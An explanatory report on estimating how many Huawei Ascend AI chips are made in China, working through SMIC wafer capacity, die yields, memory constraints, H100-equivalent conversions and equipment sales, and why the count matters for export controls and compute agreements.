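# Counting AI chips made in a country's own fabs when no foreign sales or customs records cover them

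## What has to be counted, and which records are missing

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running AI models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres. The number and speed of a country's AI chips limit how large a model its developers can train and how many people they can serve. Most estimates of the world's stock start from trade statistics and the financial accounts of a few Western vendors, chiefly the American company Nvidia.

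Foreign sales and customs records miss chips that a country designs, makes and uses at home. China is the main case. US export controls have cut Chinese firms off from Nvidia's best products, and Huawei has become the largest domestic supplier with its Ascend AI chips. Huawei does not publish how many it makes, so analysts have to infer the number from factories, memory supply, dismantled chips and data centres.

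### From wafer to server

Ascend chips start as a blank silicon wafer in a factory, or fab, which prints copies of the same circuit across the wafer, layer by layer, over many weeks. Analysts measure a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process. The fab that makes Ascend chips usually belongs to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which uses what the industry calls a 7 nm-class process, some generations behind the best in Taiwan. Huawei also has links to newer fabs around Shenzhen, but the research group Epoch AI treats SMIC as Huawei's fabrication partner in a 2026 report comparing Huawei with Nvidia.

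Machines then test each circuit and saw the wafer into separate pieces, called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. These logic dies do the arithmetic and need fast memory close by. Memory makers supply it as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking thin memory dies. China's main HBM producer is CXMT, and a smaller firm, XMC, is far behind.

A packaging firm then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon dense with wiring, to make the finished chip. China's large packaging firms include JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor. Assembly can also fail, which wastes good dies and scarce memory. Huawei puts the finished chips into servers and joins the servers into bigger systems, such as the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips across 16 racks.

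Ascend chips can contain foreign parts, so a count of them is not the same as a count of what Chinese fabs can make. Epoch AI cites a teardown of one model that found logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI efforts.

Huawei's Ascend models differ in die count, die size and memory, which affects the arithmetic. The 910B has one logic die. The 910C, Huawei's most capable chip in 2025, has two, each about 665 mm². The 950, the flagship of 2026, also has two, but each is only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change, since a smaller die is less likely to have a defect. The two versions of the 950 have the same logic dies, but the 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR uses slower memory that is probably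 not HBM. The 960 follows in 2027.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, has usable figures for nine of Huawei's domestic rivals, ranging from about 470,000 chips sold by T-Head, Alibaba's chip arm, to 12,000 by Biren. Several of these rivals compete with Huawei for the same inputs. SMIC, for instance, makes chips for both Huawei and Cambricon, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and a falling share after that. Anyone estimating Ascend production from a factory's output therefore has to divide that output among its customers first.

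### What a good paper trail looks like

Nvidia is publicly traded, so it has to report revenue every quarter, and it lists revenue from data-centre computing separately. That revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. The methodology notes to Epoch AI's database of chip sales describe how Epoch converts such figures into chip counts. Epoch subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia tells investors about each one. It then divides each model's revenue by an average price derived from press reports and analysts' estimates.

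The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is a simple example. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in spring 2025. Epoch AI puts the price that year between $10,000 and $13,000, which implies roughly 350,000 to 460,000 chips. The revenue figure is reliable, so nearly all of the range in the chip count comes from the price.

The answer can also be checked against running totals that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025 for the company's two latest generations of chips outside China: 4 million Hoppers, and a Blackwell figure that amounts to 3 million. Epoch AI's model, which did not use those totals to get its counts, came within about 15% of both. Huang also put the revenue from the Hoppers at $100 billion, which implies $25,000 a chip and provides a separate check on the price assumption.

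If a company doesn't disclose how many chips it has, the number can still be estimated when its supplier reports revenue. Google doesn't disclose how many of its in-house AI chips, called TPUs, it has. But it buys them through Broadcom, a listed company that reports its revenue from AI semiconductors. Epoch AI uses that revenue to estimate Google's spending, and from that the number of chips. Similarly, ChinaTalk is most confident in its count of China's legal purchases from abroad because the sellers are public companies.

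### What is absent for Ascend

Huawei has no listed parent, and the annual accounts it publishes group its sales into broad businesses, with no line for Ascend. Even if an Ascend revenue figure leaked, an analyst would still need a price to estimate the number of chips, and prices are uncertain. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed about $20,000. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reported that Huawei had recently raised the price of that chip by 60%. Dividing revenue by the old price for chips sold at the new one would overstate their number by 60%.

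Huawei does not give unit totals for Ascend either, though it does for other products. In October 2026 it announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, its processors for phones and similar devices, since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, 2026). For Ascend, the public gets rankings and market shares. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, and the company conceded in its press release that statistics on Nvidia's Chinese market share are hard to gather (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. Neither statement gives a chip count unless one already knows the size of the market.

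Huawei's most useful disclosure is a count of systems. At its annual conference in September 2026, it announced that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of the 910C, as TechNode reported in *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each is a full CloudMatrix with 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 chips. This minimum covers only one chip model and is uncertain, since some of the systems may be smaller. It also leaves out any 910Cs in ordinary servers.

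Customs records can help track foreign chips entering China, but they don't include an Ascend trucked from a Chinese packaging plant to Inner Mongolia. Even smuggled foreign chips can leave traces in the data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets as a likely sign of smuggling. Trade data are also imprecise; OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), for example, uses the customs code for all processors and controllers to approximate trade in AI chips. To include China's own chips, Epoch AI has to add domestic production figures to the customs data in its database of chip imports. On that basis, its *AI chips* page puts China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about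 10%.

Exports would create some of the missing sales and customs records, but only for the chips that leave the country. Huawei plans few exports because it cannot yet meet demand at home, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026), though The Straits Times reports that it is exploring Malaysia and Egypt as markets.

### Dies, packages, shipments and working chips

Published totals do not all count the same thing. An analyst may be counting dies made, chips packaged, chips shipped to customers, or chips installed and working, and these quantities can differ by a factor of two or more.

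Confusing dies with packages causes the largest counting errors. Huang's slide in late 2025 showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but according to the small print, Nvidia was counting each of the two dies in a package as a GPU, so Epoch AI halved the figure to 3 million. The same error is possible with Ascend chips. Three million dies would be enough for three million 910B chips, but for at most 1.5 million of the two-die 910C, and fewer after packaging losses. When memory is the scarce part, as Epoch AI believes it is for Huawei, finished logic dies also accumulate in a stockpile, or die bank, and become chips a year later or never.

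Two correct totals for the same year can also differ because of timing. Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished chip, so a wafer that CXMT starts in September counts toward the next year's chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns dies and memory to the quarter in which manufacturers use them, not the quarter in which the finished chips are sold.

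The gap between the number of chips packaged and the number shipped is probably small for Huawei at the moment, because a company that cannot meet demand has little reason to hold finished stock. The gap is not always small, since Cambricon's accounts for 2025 show about 10,000 more units made than sold. Writers often ignore the distinction. Epoch AI's report gives 800,000 as the number of Ascends Huawei produced in 2025 and later uses the same number for shipments. It also compares its estimate of 2026 production, 1.5 million, with a Wall Street Journal report about how many Huawei expects to ship.

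It is harder still to tell whether a delivered chip is working, even when its owner discloses figures. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", but Epoch AI could not be sure whether that meant delivered or switched on. ChinaTalk's total for China does not subtract chips that have burnt out, and Epoch AI's sales figures do not subtract retired or failed chips, so both are closer to totals of all chips ever sold than to counts of chips now running.

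### Adding up unlike chips

Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, put Chinese chipmakers' deliveries at 1.65 million AI GPUs. That total gives a 910C the same weight as a chip one-fifth as fast. Analysts correct for this by counting in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. To convert a chip, they divide its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, about 1,979 trillion a second.

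The 910C shows how much judgement this can involve. Published specifications give it 780 to 800 trillion operations a second, but for 16-bit numbers. No 8-bit figure is available, so Epoch AI assumes that the rate doubles, to between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion. Dividing by 1,979 gives a value between 0.76 and 0.81 H100e, and Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.77. For the 910B the same steps give about 0.34. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs:

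600,000 × 0.77 + 200,000 × 0.34 ≈ 530,000 H100e

Its 90% interval, the range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, runs from 450,000 to 620,000.

ChinaTalk's tally of all Chinese designers shows how much the conversion changes the picture. The last column divides computing power by chips.

| Designer | Chips sold (cumulative) | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
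| Huawei, Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei, Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 | 0.19 |

Huawei accounts for about half of the chips and more than three quarters of the computing power, so an error about Huawei matters more than errors about all the other firms combined. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei data from Epoch AI, which combines the estimates of outside analysts, so the two sources provide only one estimate for Huawei. ChinaTalk considers its domestic total fairly reliable because the numbers come from company reports, but that reason does not apply to Huawei, though it may apply to some of the smaller firms.

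H100e measures only rated arithmetic speed, so it ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The 950PR and the 950DT get the same score because they share their logic dies, though the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast (4 terabytes a second against 1.6). ChinaTalk gives the H20 as another example. It has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's contemporary H200, yet is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' queries, which depends heavily on memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for that kind of work that accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by the new index, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

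Rated speed also doesn't account for software. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so more of an Ascend chip's rated speed goes unused. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

Because H100e is based on 8-bit arithmetic, the new 950DT scores below the older 910C. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.5 H100e. It is faster with 4-bit numbers, but the measure ignores those. This is one reason why Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 rises by almost 90% in chips, from 800,000 to 1.5 million, but only by about two thirds in H100e, from 530,000 to 880,000. The two growth rates are easy to confuse when they are quoted without units.

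### Why the count matters

ChinaTalk wants a credible number so that the US government can tell whether its export controls work. The count would have to meet a higher standard under an international agreement to limit AI development. If governments agreed to cap their computing power, or to put large clusters under supervision, each would have to declare the chips it already had, and the others would need a rough estimate of how many it should declare. Any chips missing from this baseline estimate could go to an undeclared project.

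Current estimates have wide margins of error. ChinaTalk's 90% range for China's domestically designed chips runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, a spread of 540,000. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times, which comes to roughly 80,000 H100e. The spread is more than six times that amount, so a government could leave a data centre of that size out of its declaration and the total would still look plausible to outsiders.

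A baseline that counted only the systems outsiders can confirm would be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who charted the growth of AI computing treated the Chinese data, which covered only verified systems, as a lower bound. Inspections could narrow the range, but inspectors also need an outside estimate to judge when they have found most of the chips. If that estimate is too high, an honest declaration looks like concealment, and the other parties search for chips that do not exist.

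## Evidence from wafer capacity and yield

Without sales records for Ascend chips, an analyst can estimate how many wafers SMIC starts and how many working dies each wafer yields. Multiplying the two gives an estimated upper limit on the number of Ascend chips with SMIC-made logic dies.

### The formula

The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

good dies per year = 12 × W × s × N × Y

W is the number of wafer starts per month, s is the share of those wafers that carry AI chips, N is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, and Y is the yield.

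N takes a little geometry, because dies are rectangles and wafers are round. The usual approximation is:

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm in advanced fabs, and A is the area of one die in square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by the area of a 666 mm² die gives 106. The subtracted term removes about 26 dies that the wafer's edge cuts off, leaving 80.

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random and independently of each other, so that their number per die follows a Poisson distribution:

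Y = e^(−D₀A)

D₀ is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A is the die area, now in square centimetres, and e is the constant, about 2.718. D₀ × A is the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 1 cm² yields 90% and a die of 6.66 cm² yields 51%. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 70% on one die yields 49% on a die twice as large.

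### A worked estimate for 2026

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, used this method in a 2026 forecast of China's chip supply. Grunewald assumes that SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month and that Huawei gets 75% of them and uses half of its share for AI chips. The calculation uses a die of 666 mm², about the size of the dies in the 910C, and a yield of 46.7%, the average of three reported yields (35%, 40% and 65%).

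| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 60,000 wafers × 12 months | 720,000 wafers a year |
| × 75% for Huawei | 540,000 wafers |
| × 50% for AI chips | 270,000 wafers |
| × 80 dies per wafer | 21.6 million dies |
| × 46.7% yield | 10.1 million good dies |

Grunewald's own median is 9.4 million. A small gap is normal, because the median of a product of uncertain numbers usually differs from the product of their central values.

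Ten million dies would be enough for five million 910Cs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar estimate of more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint. The agreement is weak evidence, because both figures assume that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is only 1.5 million Ascends because memory is a constraint.

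JP Morgan analysts forecast far fewer dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, they expected Huawei to get 800,000 to 850,000 dies from Chinese fabs in 2026, counted in units of a 700 mm² die. About 76 dies of that size fit on a wafer. At Grunewald's yield, making that many dies would take fewer than 2,000 wafers a month, while Grunewald allots 22,500 to Ascend. Even at a 20% yield, it would take only about 4,500. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in how many wafers SMIC has or how many of them Huawei uses for AI chips.

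The formula also helps catch errors in published claims. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, of which about 750,000 would work at a yield of 46.7%. Tom's Hardware repeats the claim as several million chips a year, which fits the arithmetic. The same article attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of more than five million dies in the last quarter of 2026, using half of SMIC's output and a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months comes to 7.2 million dies before any losses, so five million working dies would require a yield of about 70%.

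### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% change in the wafer, share or yield figure changes the result by 10%. The most uncertain figure therefore adds the most uncertainty to the result. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at Grunewald's values.

| Input | Grunewald's value | Range | Good dies (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers per month | 60,000 | 20,000 to 80,000 | 3.4 to 13.4 |
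| Huawei's share of them | 75% | 50% to 90% | 6.7 to 12.1 |
| Share of Huawei's wafers for AI chips | 50% | 16% to 80% | 3.2 to 16.1 |
| Yield | 46.7% | 18% to 65% | 3.9 to 14.0 |

The capacity range runs from the lowest published figure for early 2026 to SemiAnalysis's figure for 2027. The low yield of 18% comes from a comparison with phone chips, explained below. The range for Huawei's share and the upper end for AI chips are only illustrative.

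The 16% comes from SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025, in which Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At 45,000 wafers a month and Grunewald's yield, SMIC could have made 20 million dies. Ascend chips would then have used about 12% of SMIC's advanced capacity, or 16% of the three quarters that Grunewald assigns to Huawei. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since SMIC didn't reach 45,000 wafers a month until the end of the year.

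The split between AI chips and Huawei's other products therefore affects the result most, followed by capacity and yield. If the four errors are independent, the top of their combined range is about thirteen times the bottom (this adds the squares of the logarithms of the four ratios). JP Morgan's and Grunewald's forecasts differ by roughly the same factor.

Die area adds little error, because anyone with a dismantled chip can measure it. If SMIC's version of the die were 700 mm², as Tom's Hardware suspects, the total would fall from 10.1 million to 9.2 million.

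### Testing the yield

SMIC and Huawei do not publish yields for Ascend chips, and press reports of them rely on unnamed sources and bank analysts. In February 2025 the Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips at nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). Huawei was aiming for 60%, which the newspaper described as the industry standard for such chips. Three months later the Japanese bank Mizuho estimated the 910C's yield at about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

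Phone chips offer a way to check these figures because SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin phone processors on the same 7 nm-class processes. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size with the 137 mm² Kirin 9020. If 70% of those dies work, the Poisson model gives a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, an 800 mm² die would yield 12%, and a 666 mm² die, the size Grunewald uses, would yield 18%. Both are less than half the yields that the Financial Times and Grunewald use.

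One easy way out is that the 70% is wrong. Epoch AI assumed it for the sake of the example and did not measure it. Running the model in the other direction shows what the phone chip would have to yield for each Ascend figure to be right:

| Yield at 666 mm² | Defects per cm² | Yield of the 137 mm² phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 72% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 83% |
| 46.7% | 0.11 | 86% |
| 65% | 0.06 | 92% |

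Epoch AI's illustration agrees well with the 20% yield the Financial Times gave for early 2024. For an AI chip to yield 40%, a phone chip made on the same process would have to yield 83%. That is plausible, because SMIC had by then used the process for several generations of Kirin phone chips.

Another explanation is that Huawei uses defective dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Nvidia designs its chips with spare parts, so that a defect usually only slows the chip or disables a redundant component. An AI die repeats the same computing core many times, so a bad core is easy to switch off. If defects are harmless in some part of the die, only the remaining area belongs in the Poisson formula. To raise the yield from 18% to 46.7% at the same defect density, defects would have to be harmless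 in about 56% of the die's area. That seems possible for a chip made up mostly of repeated blocks. Some of the counted chips would then be slower than the specification, so multiplying the chip count by the specified speed would overstate their total computing power.

Writers can easily confuse defective dies with unusable ones, as a Korean report about the 910B shows. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that in some automatic translations of the report, four out of five processors failed, while in others, four out of five had defects but could perhaps still be sold at lower speeds. The yield is 20% under the first translation but could be far higher under the second.

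Defects also tend to cluster, contrary to what the Poisson model assumes. When several fall on the same die they spoil only one die, and more of the others survive. Engineers often use a formula that allows for this:

Y = (1 + D₀A/α)^(−α)

Smaller values of the parameter α mean more clustering. If a phone chip again yields 70%, a 666 mm² die yields 26% with an α of 2 and 32% with an α of 1. Unless clustering is extreme, it therefore closes at most about half of the gap to 46.7% on its own.

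Some of the reports may also describe different stages of production. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li) compares the newer 40% figure with earlier reports of 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C. The 910C consists of two 910B dies, so the 20% figure could come from multiplying the yields of both dies (25%) and then allowing for packaging losses. According to a CSIS passage posted on the forum SemiWiki, about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would give 19%. Packaging firms normally test dies before mounting them, so 20% would be the wrong number to use in the die formula.

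Finally, some reports may be wrong, or may describe chips with dies from TSMC, whose yield is not evidence of SMIC's. The 65% in Grunewald's average is the most doubtful of the three figures. It is above the target Huawei had set in early 2025, and it would require a phone chip to yield 92%. Without the 65% figure, the average drops to 37.5% and the total to 8.1 million dies.

Bloomberg more recently reported yields of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another SMIC customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Cambricon's best chips are made on the same N+2 process as the 910C, so the difference from 40% must come from their size or design, how many faulty dies each firm can salvage, or an error in one of the reports. Most of this evidence points to a yield between 20% and 50% for a die of about 666 mm², which gives 4.3 to 10.8 million dies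 in Grunewald's model.

### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

Most of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects for 2026 use a smaller die than the 910C. About 143 of the 950's 400 mm² dies fit on a wafer. At the defect density that corresponds to Grunewald's 46.7% yield, 63% of them would work, or about 90 per wafer, enough for 45 chips. A wafer of 910C dies gives 37 good dies, enough for 18 or 19 chips.

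Each 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about 23 H100e, compared with 14 for a wafer of 910Cs. If defects are as common as in Epoch AI's phone example, the advantage is larger, with 25 chips per wafer for the 950 and seven for the 910C. This fits the view in TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese chip firms reasonable yields and large volumes.

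The comparison assumes that defects are equally common on both chips' processes. This favors the 950, because its dies come from N+3, a newer version of the 7 nm-class process with more demanding patterning. No yield for N+3 is public. The closest figure is a March 2025 claim in TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) that SMIC's "5 nm" wafers yielded a third as much as TSMC's. That ratio is of little use in the formula without a die size or TSMC's yield.

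The change of die affects an estimate of 2026 production more than most disputes about yield do. If all of Grunewald's 270,000 wafers were used for the 950's die, they would produce about 24 million good dies at the same defect density, and the ceiling would rise from five million chips to twelve million.

### Testing the capacity

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity rest mostly on the equipment it has bought. Patel and colleagues estimate 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below for the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call this conservative. CSIS heard that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers at 7 nm by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

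In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gave a much lower figure. Two people told the newspaper that China wanted to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. The article doesn't say that these figures are monthly, but other outlets read them that way, and 20,000 wafers a year would be far too few for Huawei's phones alone. The figures cover the whole country, so SMIC's output cannot be larger.

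Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* compares Nikkei's baseline with SemiAnalysis's figure, by then about 50,000, and with one from the bank UBS. UBS put the "combined capacity expansion" at advanced fabs at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026. It is unclear whether these are totals or yearly additions. Tom's Hardware also interprets them as including older processes, from 28 nm down. If so, SMIC's 7 nm-class lines would account for much less than the full amount.

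Part of the gap between 20,000 and 50,000 may arise because Nikkei's informants spoke of output, while SemiAnalysis estimates capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines before it could get the supporting equipment, and that those machines might not form production lines that year. An estimate based on machine purchases would count some of these idle machines as capacity. Output also trails capacity by months while a fab is expanding.

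TrendForce (2025) reported in August that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. This does not settle the matter, because the result depends on the starting figure. Doubling 45,000 wafers would give 90,000, well above SemiAnalysis's forecast, while doubling just under 20,000 would give just under 40,000.

As a rough check, we can estimate how many wafers Huawei's known products would need. Huawei has reported 100 million Kirin products since 2023, or about 33 million a year. A wafer holds about 459 dies of 137 mm², so at yields of 70% to 86% these products would need 7,000 to 8,600 wafers a month. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 consists of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. At the defect densities implied by those yields, and if a quarter of the chips are lost in packaging, they would need 5,200 to 11,500 wafers a month.

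The total is about 12,000 to 20,000 wafers. If Huawei gets three quarters of SMIC's advanced output, that output would be 16,000 to 27,000 wafers, much closer to Nikkei's figure than to SemiAnalysis's. These numbers don't rule out a capacity of 45,000 or more, because Huawei also needs wafers for other chips, its phone sales may now be above their three-year average, and SMIC may be making Ascend dies that are stored until memory is available. On the other hand, some of the 910Cs may use TSMC dies, which would reduce the number of SMIC wafers needed. A model that starts from 60,000 wafers should still include an explanation of how the remaining wafers are used.

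SMIC's newer disclosures do not help much. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Applied to 60,000 wafers, that rate would mean about 56,000 starts, but it averages the whole company, including its many older lines. An executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly describe any of its facilities as advanced. Liang and Li's (2026) commentary, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, suggests that advanced lines were still scarce in July, which fits a low figure better than a high one.

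SMIC is also no longer the only chipmaker to count. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to its competitor Hua Hong at the government's direction. Hua Hong could reach several thousand 7 nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. If 5,000 of these wafers a month went to dies of 666 mm², they would add about 2.2 million good dies a year at Grunewald's yield. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei is also building its own fabs, and TrendForce relayed a claim that three such plants could together outproduce SMIC's comparable lines. In early 2026, Nikkei Asia still described one Huawei-linked chipmaker as a site for pilot lines and another as preparing to start production, so the two probably added little that year.

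### The lag from wafer to chip

JP Morgan's analysts estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, with six months for SMIC to process the wafer and two for packaging and assembly, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a wafer of the same class.

The main reason is that SMIC has no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns in one pass. It uses older deep ultraviolet machines and builds up each fine layer in several steps. Ahmad and Wagner found wires only 32.5 nm apart in the lowest metal layer of a Kirin 9030, a phone chip made on the N+3 process. They infer that SMIC used quadruple patterning there, where TSMC uses double patterning on a comparable process. TSMC's first 7 nm processes were much faster even though they didn't use EUV either, so Tom's Hardware suspects that SMIC has too few of the better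 machines or a less efficient fab.

When capacity is growing, the lag lowers any estimate of finished chips. Chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between about May 2025 and April 2026. If SemiAnalysis's 45,000 and 60,000 are year-end figures and capacity grows evenly between them, the average over those twelve months would be only about 46,000 wafers, even if SMIC had already reached 45,000 by May 2025. With Grunewald's other inputs, that average would give 7.7 million dies' worth of finished chips in 2026, about a quarter less than with 60,000 wafers. The rest would still be on wafers or in packaging plants at the end of the year.

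Logic dies also take longer to make than memory. Given Epoch AI's figure of five months for memory, SMIC has to start the logic dies about three months before CXMT starts the memory that goes with them. If there is then too little memory, the dies are already in production.

### Phones or AI chips

SMIC makes Kirin and Ascend dies on the same kinds of production line. The Kirin 9020 and the Ascend 910C use SMIC's N+2 process, and according to Nikkei Asia the Kirin 9030 and the latest Ascends use N+3. Switching a line from Kirin to Ascend dies requires a different set of masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, but no new building or major equipment that an outsider could notice.

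SMIC's accounts do not show the split either. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) divides the company's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 into consumer electronics (44%), smartphones (17%), computers and tablets (16%), industry and cars (17%), and connected devices and wearables (7%), with no category for data centres. When SMIC's managers mention AI, they may mean chips other than AI processors. In November 2026 Zhao attributed a record quarter partly to "AI-related chips", and the examples in Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, are power-management, specialty memory and controller chips.

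In September 2025 Patel and colleagues thought that a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, because small phone chips made more business sense when yields were poor. The 950's smaller dies weaken that argument. At Epoch AI's assumed price for a 950DT, the 45 chips from one wafer would sell for about $900,000, including the cost of memory and packaging. The same wafer could instead produce about 390 phone chips, which would each have to be worth about $2,300 to match that total. Huawei therefore has good reason to favour AI chips as long as it can get memory, since the extra logic dies earn nothing without it.

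Price and government decisions both influence who gets advanced capacity. Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help decide how much each chip designer gets, with Huawei first in line and Cambricon second. Such decisions could change the 75% in Grunewald's model as well as the 50%.

Huawei's phone business limits how its wafers can be split between AI chips and other products. In Grunewald's model, Huawei has 22,500 wafers a month for products other than AI chips. If all of them were used for phone chips, they would yield 87 to 106 million good chips a year, about as many as Huawei says it has shipped in three years. So either Huawei has fewer wafers than in the model, or far more of them are available for Ascend and other chips.

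One of these corrections raises the estimate and the other lowers it. If SMIC has 60,000 wafers a month and Huawei uses about 8,000 of its 45,000 for phones, up to 37,000 remain for Ascend, enough for 17 million dies a year. If SMIC has only 20,000 a month, Huawei gets 15,000, and the 7,000 left after phones yield about three million dies a year, or 1.5 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Logic dies would then be about as scarce as memory.

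## Evidence from chipmaking equipment and fab construction

An Ascend chip can go from wafer to data centre without crossing a border, but most of the machines that make it come from abroad. Five listed companies sell an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. They report how much of their revenue comes from China, and China's customs agency records the machines when they arrive. SemiAnalysis's high estimate of SMIC's capacity is based largely on these equipment purchases.

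### What the sales records contain

The most detailed public account is *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which collected data from all five companies. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and accounted for 39% of their revenue. The share was 44% at Tokyo Electron and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

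The committee's most useful figures for counting wafers cover ASML's lithography machines, or scanners, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML has never sold its EUV machines to China, so the best scanners Chinese fabs can get are immersion scanners, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that print finer lines by putting a layer of liquid over the wafer. China took 26% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

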